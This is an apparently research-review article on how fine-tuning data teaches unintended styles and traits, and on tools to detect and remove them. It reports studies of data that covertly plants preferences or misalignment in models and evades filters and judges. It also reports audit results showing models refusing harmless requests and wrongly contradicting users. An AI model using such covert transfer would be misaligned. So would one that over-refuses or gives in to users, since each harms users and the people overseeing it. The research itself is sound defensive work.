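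Ngo and Chattopadhyay try to exploit the effect to stop competitors from copying a model. They alter the teacher's activations so that it writes in dense jargon, digresses or pursues a dead end before correcting itself. Most of its answers remain correct, but students learn less from them. Dead ends and digressions change the reasoning as well as its presentation, so the losses they cause can't be attributed to style alone.

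A developer who wants to remove a style therefore first needs to test whether the skill survives without it. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test, because MMLU scores held up even when students lost much of their accuracy on long maths problems. The developer also needs to check that any repair preserves the intended behaviour. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers only after training it on Claude's, its GPQA score recovered, but most of the misbehaviour returned.

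The chess puzzles suggest that a successful test on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Deleting every "wait" from a dataset as a verbal tic could also teach a student model to stop checking its work, even if every final answer in the data remains correct.

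## How can unintended features be found in the data or in the model?

OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin" because people had already noticed the word. Developers who don't know what to look for can use methods that describe the data before training or examine the finished model. If they know the model has a fault, they can also trace it back to the training examples that may have caused it.

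### Labelling a dataset before training

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, label a dataset without deciding in advance what to look for. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation x, it computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and rebuilds x as x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec,

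where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The vector a is much longer than x, but training penalises the SAE for using many entries at once. Each entry therefore tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A language model names the entry after reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.

Jiang and colleagues pass every document through the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whichever model wrote the document. They record whether each entry was active anywhere in the text, which amounts to about 61,500 yes-or-no labels per document. To find features that occur together, they score each pair of labels i and j by

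NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j),

where p is the share of documents with the label or pair of labels. The score is 0 for independent labels and 1 for labels that only ever occur together. "Dog" and "pet" would also score highly, so the search discards pairs with similar meanings.

To test the search, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE search found the combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them or missed them depending on the order of the texts.

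In 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples, the search linked maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompt to "hope" in the answer. The language model had missed this link too. The link led to the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Murray and colleagues also studied and which came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the data. Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tülu 3 had learned the pattern and sometimes used the phrase even in answers about coding.

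This search can't find a feature that every example shares. In the maths data written in Spanish and in capital letters, the labels for Spanish and for capitals would both apply to every document, and the formula would give 0/0. A developer would have to compare the data with another dataset, which Jiang and colleagues do by subtracting one set's label frequencies from the other's. Comparing it with ordinary maths solutions would make the Spanish and the capitals obvious.

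Each preferred answer in preference data comes with a rejected one, so the two can be compared. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) test which SAE features differ significantly between them. They audited Dolci, an open preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to talk out of its refusals.

### Screening answers for a named trait

A persona vector measures a single trait, which the developer has to name. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used their procedure to build vectors for 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic". A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers questions under both, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Persona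 Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps only the pairs in which the encouraged answer scores at least 50 and the discouraged one less. At a chosen layer, the vector is then

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ),

where Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average activations over the tokens of the encouraged and discouraged answers in pair i.

To predict what a training example will teach, Chen and colleagues compare its answer y with the answer y′ that the model would give before training. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score as

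v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a is the average activation and x is the prompt. A positive score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does. Without the subtraction, a formal answer would get a high score for formality even if the model already wrote that way and had little to learn from it.

Writing the extra answers takes time. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 57 seconds without the subtraction. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how giving an example more weight would change the trained model, took 1,161 seconds.

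The scores that take less compute were less reliable. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets that were half harmless and half flawed, then removed the examples with the highest scores for an "evil" persona and trained again. This worked well for bad medical advice and offensive opinions, which resemble the persona. For maths solutions with mistakes, the score without the subtraction sometimes failed entirely, and Chen and colleagues' score was less reliable than influence functions.

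On real conversations from the OpenAssistant project, the simplest score did best. Training on all the data raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 per cent of examples that looked safest raised it only to 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. These tests covered malice and flattery, so they don't show whether the method can predict changes in tone or formatting.

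A vector from before fine-tuning is useful only if it still represents the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such vectors form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the trait in the weight changes without having to name it, as a step towards blocking it.

### Searching for failures with SURF

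Murray and colleagues found many of the triggers in Tülu 3 with SURF, short for Surfacing Unintended Response Failures. It needs only the ability to send a model prompts, so it also works on commercial models. The developer supplies a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is inappropriate, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also needs a stock of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian", which Murray and colleagues extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts. Each round of the search has five steps:

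1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
2. Collect the answers of the model under test.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 indicates a clear failure.
4. Add the new prompts to a "replay buffer", which keeps only the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
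5. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the stored prompts that used it. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights.

For example, an attribute behind three stored prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 75 has a weight of 245, so the search returns to it more often than to an attribute with one success. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel because each tends to settle on a different kind of prompt.

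They tested six commercial models from late 2025, as well as Tülu 3. For each model and behaviour, the table shows the percentage of the 75 final outputs that violated the rubric. "Analysis" means treating a message as a problem to solve while ignoring other needs, such as the need to respond to the user's distress.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
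|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unneeded maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These percentages don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. Fifteen searches of ten rounds each would try 54,000 prompts, all chosen to provoke one kind of failure, and keep the 75 worst results. A model that failed on one prompt in 500 could fill all 75 places with failures. A score of 0 also doesn't prove that a behaviour never occurs. GPT-5.1 scored 0 for unneeded code, yet Murray and colleagues show it turning a list of plans for different kinds of weather into a Python program.

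The failures did not depend only on the prompts' exact wording. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most of the nine searches they checked, the average failure rate was still in the tens of per cent.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who doesn't know what fault to look for can compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 real user prompts. They analysed the answers with Jiang and colleagues' SAE method and with a language model that described the differences and grouped similar descriptions.

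The two methods performed about equally well overall but detected different things. Both found that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a count confirmed a rise from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent of answers. The language model described the change as better-organised information, while the SAE method identified the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. Only the language model detected that a Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68 after training on risky financial advice.

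Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each position they computed the average difference,

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original),

where h is the activation at the middle layer. They then inserted δ into a prompt that makes the model turn an activation into a word. They also added a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerates what training has changed. A model that had learned false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began a baking manual.

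Minder and colleagues tested 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. An AI agent given these clues and allowed five prompts identified the broad purpose of 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the clues identified 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The clues also revealed that one model, fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, had acquired a preference for cats.

The developer doesn't have to name a trait or supply the training data, but needs the weights of both models. The method also depends on the data being narrow. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and the agents failed when the fine-tuning data was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. The method should therefore work better on a model trained only on maths in all-caps Spanish than on Tülu 3, whose data cover many tasks. None of the 33 models had a stylistic habit as its target,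 and the clues don't distinguish the intended subject from whatever else the examples share.

Minder and colleagues also removed the change along δ from three models. All three then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, but two became better at predicting ordinary web text. These two had evidently learned a general habit that improved their predictions on the fine-tuning data but worsened them on other text.

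Other researchers train an SAE-like dictionary on the original and fine-tuned models together to isolate what only one of them represents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found the trained behaviour in all ten of its narrowly fine-tuned test models, while the best older version it tested found it in six.

### Tracing a failure back to the data with TURF

Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from a bad answer and looks for its source in the training data. To prepare the data, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every answer. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, placing similar descriptions close together. An algorithm then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up in the same group.

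One failure that Murray and colleagues traced was the code that Tülu 3 writes in reply to formally worded questions:

1. A judge that has not seen the rubric lists ten properties of the bad answer. With the rubric in view, judges tended to write descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions", which only restate the fault.
2. Another judge, which has the rubric, picks the three properties most responsible for the failure. One was "The response provides extensive code examples".
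3. TURF retrieves the 1,000 descriptions of training answers most similar to that property.
4. It looks up the prompts that go with those answers and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions appears.
5. It describes the failing prompt in ten ways and selects the description whose group has the highest count. This was "The query employs highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 of the 1,000.

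The count of 831 shows that answers full of code usually followed formal prompts. It doesn't measure how often formal prompts led to code, which is what a trigger depends on. The count would also be unremarkable if most prompts in the whole dataset were formal. The word "elucidate" provides some of the missing evidence, because it appears mostly in one coding dataset.

A high count can also belong to a good reason for the behaviour. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that answers with code when asked to explain a sorting method without using code. The top group, with a count of 847, was prompts that mention a programming concept. A low count can still indicate a real cause. The count for Tülu 3's false claims about who made other models was 212, but the data contain just 220 prompts about the model's identity.

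### Why a match is not yet a cause

Even a much better count would show only that a feature and a behaviour occur together in the data. The model might have learned the behaviour in pretraining or from other examples. To establish a cause, researchers have to run an ablation, in which they remove or change the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Murray and colleagues did this for the rejected inventions and for "I hope it is correct", but not for formal vocabulary, where the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

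Removing the training examples that seem to cause a habit often doesn't remove the habit. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples from its own SFT data. For each of seven habits, including using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid, they ranked the examples with a language model judge and with several methods based on activations or gradients. They then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained. For every habit except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Even when they deleted all the bold markers from the data, the model used bold in as many answers as before.

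The ranking methods were not simply bad at finding examples. When Rosser and Lee mixed risky financial advice with an equal amount of harmless conversation, the judge found 97 per cent of the bad advice, and removing what it flagged eliminated emergent misalignment. They suspect that OLMo 3 picked up the other habits before SFT, from earlier training data that included Tülu 3's data, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. Training on coding problems alone also produced the habits, apart from refusal, though some were weaker. The phrase "I hope it is correct" differs because Tülu 3 did not get it from pretraining. Rosser and Lee used LoRA and about 1 per cent of the full dataset, so the data might have more influence in a complete SFT run.

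Retraining without the suspect data can confirm that it caused a behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a rise in compliance with harmful requests to particular preference pairs in OLMo 2's training data. Removing the 30,000 most suspect of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent.

### What these searches miss

Most of these methods use a language model to describe or judge text, and that model may share the habits of the model being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 helped judge the SURF outputs, including its own, and had the lowest scores for refusing harmless requests and wrongly contradicting users. These low scores could reflect a real strength, especially since it scored highest of the six commercial models for unneeded code. But a model that tends to refuse certain harmless requests may also rate those refusals as reasonable. Human checks or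 a judge from another developer would help distinguish between these explanations.

Some features have no visible form that a judge could describe. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on data that appeared unrelated to Ronald Reagan. The model then named Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4 per cent of the time, up from 9.4 per cent before fine-tuning. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected anything in the data.

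Wang and colleagues tried to predict such effects by averaging the model's activations on the training examples and adding the average to its activations while it answered questions. For a similar dataset that favoured pandas, they predicted a rate of 25.8 per cent, and the actual rate was 30.0 per cent. For Reagan they predicted only 22.0 per cent. For New York they predicted a rise from 75.8 to 83.0 per cent, but training reduced the rate to 3.4 per cent. They also picked the best result from a range of strengths, which may make the method look more accurate than it is. A developer would still have to think of asking about pandas.

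Comparing answers has a similar weakness. Kempf and colleagues examined a model that had learned to assume its users were women, but both of their methods missed this because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts.

The results of a search after SFT can also go out of date. Later training strengthened some of Tülu 3's triggers and weakened others. It can also create new ones. In the Goodfire study, OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. A developer who searched only after SFT would have missed this trigger because it did not yet exist.

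Tracing a habit to reinforcement learning is harder still, because the model writes its own training answers as it learns. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small model for replying to a nonsense word with another nonsense word, so it was known which answers had taught the habit. Methods that compared gradients with the target behaviour found these answers at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, ignoring the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. The methods had mostly found steps at which the model learned something, whether or not it was the target behaviour.

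## Can the training data be changed so that only the skill is taught?

A developer who has found an unwanted feature can change the data before training. The simplest change is to delete the examples that show it. The developer can also add examples without the feature, rewrite the answers, or have the student model write the parts of each answer that carry the style.

### Deleting examples

Filtering is easy because it needs only a test for the unwanted feature. It suits features that appear in only some of the answers, but if every answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, it deletes the whole dataset. Removing only the most heavily Spanish answers doesn't help, because the model still learns the style from the rest.

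A developer could instead keep only text to which the student model already assigns high probability, since text in an unfamiliar style should score low. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes how applying this filter to a teacher's reasoning also removes the teacher's most valuable steps, such as an unusual way of breaking up a problem, because those are unfamiliar too. Filtering can also come too late. When Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the data, the model still used bold as often as before.

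### Adding counterexamples

Counterexamples work well against triggers. If formal wording predicts code in the training data, a developer can add formally worded questions with ordinary answers, much as Murray and colleagues reduced false rejections by adding true inventions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, treat fine-tuning on balanced data as the standard to match. Their own method comes close to that standard without changing the model, by editing the shortcut in each test input and averaging the model's predictions over the edited versions. They wanted an alternative because most training-time remedies require labelled data, access to the weights and a lot of computing power.

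Balancing is less useful when the unwanted feature is in the answer. Suppose a share q of the maths answers uses capitals, and the model gives capitals a probability p. The average loss on that choice is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. Adding one plain answer for every answer in capitals therefore teaches the model to use capitals about half the time. To get rid of the capitals, the plain answers have to replace the others.

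Plain answers to other questions, such as travel questions, instead teach the model to use capitals only for maths. In the earlier toy model, which had a general habit b and a habit w tied to maths, these examples push b down and leave w unchanged. That may be enough if the developer only wants to keep capitals out of other conversations.

Writing counterexamples can also introduce new correlations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score answers. A language model edits an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, but the edit may also change something else, such as the length. The paper therefore adds examples that match a pair of answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, since neither answer addresses the question. SFT has no equivalent of a tie because it only trains the model to imitate answers.

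### Rewriting the answers

Rewriting can keep an example that a filter would delete. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) define the task as rewriting each example to meet a chosen criterion while changing it as little as possible. In their experiments, they used a language model to remove private information and toxic language, but they did not test removing a style.

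In an experiment on what rewriting can preserve, researchers generated descriptions of 10,000 invented companies, in which the current chief executive's name was public and the incoming one's was private. They then trained small Gemini models on three versions of the data.

| Training data | Public questions answered correctly | Private questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
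| Redacted by a commercial detection service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The commercial service removed names whether or not they were private, so the model learned nothing useful from what remained.

A second experiment used 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for abuse. Rewriting lowered the average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13. Gemini Pro 1.5 then classified whether a fine-tuned model's answers came from a language model. It failed to identify them 31 per cent of the time, up from 4.2 per cent before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had evidently picked up some of the board's human style, although the abuse was largely gone. A rewriter that removes one feature and otherwise changes as little as possible tends to preserve the rest of the style, including any spurious features the developer hasn't noticed.

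Rewriting can take up to about a third as much computation as a training run on the same data. It needs less if a small model can do the work, and a small Gemini model outperformed Gemini Pro 1.5 at removing personal data after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Rewriting can also introduce errors. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues saw a few rewrites that replaced a variable name with a placeholder, which can break a program. *RefineX* (2025) reports that a capable model rewriting pretraining documents often altered their structure or meaning, even when the prompt was designed to prevent unnecessary changes. A single wrong digit makes a maths solution wrong, so a developer would have to recheck every rewritten answer.

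It is also unclear what a neutral style would be, since any rewriter has its own habits. One option is to have the student model do the rewriting. *RAFT* (2026) has it restate each reference answer in its own words before training, then uses a filter to check that the meaning is unchanged. However, the student often doesn't understand an answer well enough to restate it. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) replaces any rewrite that fails the check with the original answer, which brings back the unwanted style. Rewrites failed much less often when the rewriter was trained by reinforcement learning than when it was given a fixed prompt.

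A simplified theory gives one reason to let the student choose the wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear classifier that can express each of two answers in several ways. It proves that under certain conditions, imitating a teacher's preferred wording causes wrong answers even if the teacher is always right, while rewarding the model for any correct wording does not. Suppose a teacher always writes "Yes" but varies between "No", "Nope" and "Incorrect". If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, the negative answers total 0.6, yet the most probable word is "Yes". The proof covers only one-token answers and a model that starts with no preference between wordings, which is far from a real chat model.

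### TESSY

Huang and colleagues developed a method called TESSY in which the teacher and student write each training answer together. They divide tokens into capability tokens, which help to solve the task, and style tokens, which express tone or link one thought to the next. The teacher should supply the first kind and the student the second:

yᵢ ~ P_teacher for a capability token, and yᵢ ~ P_student for a style token.

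The difficulty is knowing when to switch, because neither model stops by itself at the end of a linking phrase. TESSY lets each model write too much and then deletes the excess:

1. The student starts the reasoning and writes up to 20 tokens, typically beginning with something like "Okay, let's see."
2. A small model, the boundary predictor, labels each token. TESSY deletes everything from the first capability token onwards.
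3. The teacher continues from there with up to 20 tokens, and a second predictor deletes everything from the first style token onwards.
4. The two models alternate until the reasoning is complete. If a predictor finds nothing to delete, the same model carries on.
5. The student writes the final answer alone.

In one example, the task is to remove a string by deleting palindromes. The student writes "Alternatively, here's an idea:" and the teacher adds the formula for pairing one letter with a later one.

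Huang and colleagues trained the predictors on 100,000 passages from each model, in which the teacher had marked the style phrases. Predictors trained on 500 passages worked nearly as well. The main experiment used GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, Qwen3-8B as the student and 80,000 programming questions. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent on two coding benchmarks and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions unrelated to the training data.

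| Source of the training answers | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.09 | 18.75 | 60.16 |
| Student, best of five chosen by the teacher | 54.55 | 18.32 | 60.61 |
| Student, after seeing a teacher's answer | 51.50 | 14.22 | 60.61 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.33 | 14.01 | 60.42 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 47.90 | 12.50 | 54.29 |
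| Half the examples from each model | 45.51 | 11.85 | 57.39 |
| Teacher only | 41.32 | 8.73 | 55.81 |
| TESSY | 62.87 | 25.43 | 59.34 |

The teacher wrote about 78 per cent of the tokens in the TESSY data, so a large amount of teacher text is not harmful in itself. But the alternatives to TESSY were weak, because every one of them left the student worse at these two benchmarks than no training. Teacher-only data did help some other students. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 5.82 to 11.42 per cent on OJBench, only slightly below the 12.50 per cent that the model reached with TESSY. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had more to lose because its developers had already trained it more thoroughly.

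Length may explain part of the result. TESSY's answers were on average about 7,600 tokens shorter than GPT-OSS-120B's, and the tests stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 40,000 tokens. A student that had learned to reason for longer would reach that limit more often. The researchers did not test teacher answers of the same length as TESSY's.

### Do the labels separate skill from style?

The instructions for marking style phrases cover hesitation, transitions and narration, and list "but if" and "for example" as examples. Yet "but if" may introduce the case that breaks a proposed solution, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge evidence that words such as "Wait" help models reason. When the student writes "Alternatively", it determines that the approach will change, and the teacher only supplies the new approach. The student also usually determines when the thinking stops. Some of the skill of managing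 a solution is therefore classed as style.

The final answer is an even clearer case, because the student writes all of it, including the program that the benchmark tests. Huang and colleagues also tried TESSY with the teacher writing the final answer. The OJBench scores below combine that result with the figures above.

| | Teacher's final answer | Student's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's reasoning | 8.7 | 12.5 |
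| Alternating reasoning | 11.9 | 25.4 |

Each change adds three or four points by itself, but the two together add almost 17, so alternating between style and capability tokens is only part of the explanation. A student may benefit most when both the reasoning and the answer resemble its own writing.

TESSY also assumes that style and skill occupy separate tokens. It would not remove Spanish or capitals from the maths data, because the tokens that state the solution are in Spanish capitals. Tone and formality also run through a whole answer. Developers also have to make new data for every student model. Qwen3-8B scored 1.94 points lower on OJBench when the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, rather than Qwen3-8B itself, wrote the student's share of its training data.

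### Corrections in the student's own style

A simpler approach is to ask the teacher to imitate the student. Huang and colleagues tried this by showing GPT-OSS-120B a sample answer from Qwen3-8B. The teacher's final answers closely resembled the student's, but training on them still severely damaged the student, perhaps because a prompt has less control over a long chain of reasoning.

Imitation worked better in an experiment with web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) first trained small models on successful runs by GPT-5.5, then let them attempt the tasks themselves. When a small model failed, GPT-5.5 identified the first step that led to the failure and rewrote that step and all later ones. Each step contained some reasoning, a plan, notes and one action, such as a click. In the prompt, Ishmam and Marino included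 three samples of the small model's writing, with the actions removed, and asked GPT-5.5 to copy only the style and keep its own decision.

In one case, the student had just bought some juice and clicked on a search box to look for the next product. GPT-5.5 corrected this to returning to the shop page first, both in its own style and in the student's. It kept the layout of the student's plan when it wrote in the student's style, but replaced the plan with a differently organised one when it wrote in its own.

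The table shows the percentage of TimeWarp benchmark tasks that Qwen 3.5 4B completed after training on each kind of correction. Before this training, it completed 29.8 per cent.

| Corrections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| By the teacher in its own style | 33.0% |
| By the teacher in the student's style | 41.1% |
| By the teacher, then restyled by the student | 25.9% |
| By the student | 24.3% |

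All four runs used the same modified loss, so the loss doesn't explain the differences between them. The student's style scored 8.1 points higher than the teacher's, about twice the standard error of the difference. But the wording of the reasoning may not be the only thing that changed, because the teacher was told to keep the same decision and may not have done so. Restyling by the student scored low, which shows the risk of methods like RAFT. Ishmam and Marino think the second pass can damage the reasoning.

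The choice of teacher also mattered. With the same prompts and samples, the student completed 33.3 per cent of tasks when Claude Opus 5 made the corrections and 26.9 per cent when Qwen-3.8 27B did. These experiments did not measure whether the student had picked up the teacher's verbal habits.

### Traits with no visible trace

All these methods assume that a person or a model can see the unwanted feature in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this isn't always possible, in a study of what they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the prompt is "192, 437, 362, 144, 711" and the teacher continues "654, 823, 571". Cloud's team discarded anything except numbers in the requested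 format and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model without the instruction about owls, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an explanation. For a prompt p and response r, they define the preference gap

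G = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − the average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p).

If the teacher writes r under the biased instruction, the average of G cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes what the teacher tends to write. The numbers are therefore slightly more probable for a model that loves owls. SFT makes the student more likely to produce these numbers, and the student can do that by becoming more like a model with the biased instruction. The gap in a single example correlates only weakly with the effect of one training step (0.05 to 0.27). But when the researchers grouped examples by their gaps, the group averages correlated strongly with the change over 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85).

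The gap may be different for a student with different weights, which would explain why the effect is much weaker between different models. Researchers still disagree about whether the effect requires a shared base model. Some experiments with ordinary text transferred a preference between different models, but Feng and colleagues report that readers could often find subtle traces of the preference in that text, and that number lists produced only weak transfer between models.

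Gisler and colleagues found that rewriting training data can pass on the preferences of the model that rewrites it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only paraphrases that a judge model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and used other filters to remove related words. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano chose dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still increased the choice of dolphins by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the transfer through paraphrases with Llama-3.1-8B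 and a preference for tigers.

A better filter may find little to remove. *Imprinting* (2026) compared two teachers, one that accepted harmful requests and one that avoided them. They chose different next tokens at only about 2 per cent of positions, and the words involved were not obviously related to safety. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) omitted from the loss the first token in each example on which teacher and student differed. With 60,000 examples, this lowered its measure of transfer only from 8.5 to 7.1.

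The training method can matter more than how the data is filtered. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning and 87 per cent after LoRA at rank 1. More unique examples also strengthened the effect. A developer who uses LoRA to limit what a model learns from its data could therefore increase this kind of transfer.

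The main risk in rewriting training data is that the rewriter shares the student's base model and has an unwanted trait. When a student rewrites its own training data, the base model is necessarily shared. This seems safe enough if the student is unmodified, since training on neutral paraphrases did not significantly increase the preference for dolphins or eagles. It is riskier if earlier fine-tuning or a system prompt has given the rewriter a persona.

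In these experiments, the preference came from the model that did the rewriting and not from the original sentences, so they do not show that an author's style survives rewriting by an unbiased model. They also tested preferences and misalignment, which may not be visible in a paraphrase, whereas a developer can check whether Spanish or capitals are gone by reading the new text. For a hidden preference, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

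## Can the style be suppressed token by token?

TESSY separates style from capability by writing new training answers. A developer can also leave the answers alone and change how much each token counts in the loss. The weighted loss is

L = −Σₜ wₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t of the training answer and wₜ is that token's weight. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, so the push on the correct token changes from 1 − pₜ to wₜ(1 − pₜ). If the weight is 0, the model still reads the token as part of the text but doesn't learn to write it. Nobody labels millions of tokens by hand, so these methods need a rule that sets the weights automatically.

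### Weighting by probability

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which Yongliang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, weights each token by its probability, so wₜ = pₜ. ProFit ignores every token whose probability is below a threshold and gives the rest full weight. Both use the probabilities of the model being trained, so the weights change as it learns.

The table applies these rules to the invented 200-token answer from the discussion of the loss. It gives the total push on each part of the answer, with ProFit's threshold set at 0.1.

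| Part of the answer | Tokens | Probability of each | SFT | DFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 20 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Familiar phrasing | 150 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| Unfamiliar style | 30 | 0.05 | 28.5 | 1.4 | 0 |

The unfamiliar style's share of the push falls from 51 per cent under SFT to 7 per cent under DFT. But this works only because the solution tokens were already fairly probable. If the skill were new to the model and its tokens also started at a probability of 0.05, DFT would cut their push from 19.0 to about 1, and ProFit would give them none.

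In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend the rule with a test on real answers. Gemini 3 Pro labelled tokens as core to the reasoning or trivial, and the small model Qwen3-4B-Base supplied their probabilities. The core tokens were mostly probable, and most of the improbable tokens were trivial, but some were core. ProFit would also ignore many of the improbable words, such as "Perhaps", that Li, Xi and colleagues classed as key reasoning tokens.

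ProFit's benefit also varied greatly between models. After training on 2,000 examples, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 41.4 per cent accuracy over five benchmarks with SFT, 50.3 with DFT and 52.3 with ProFit. Much of the gain came from avoiding damage, because SFT lowered the model's GSM8K score from 82.5 to 55.4 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, ProFit beat SFT by only 0.3 points, and DFT did 4.3 points worse than SFT. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about improbable tokens holds mainly for tasks that depend on logic. Even on science questions, raising the threshold slightly lowered the score, perhaps because rare names fell below it.

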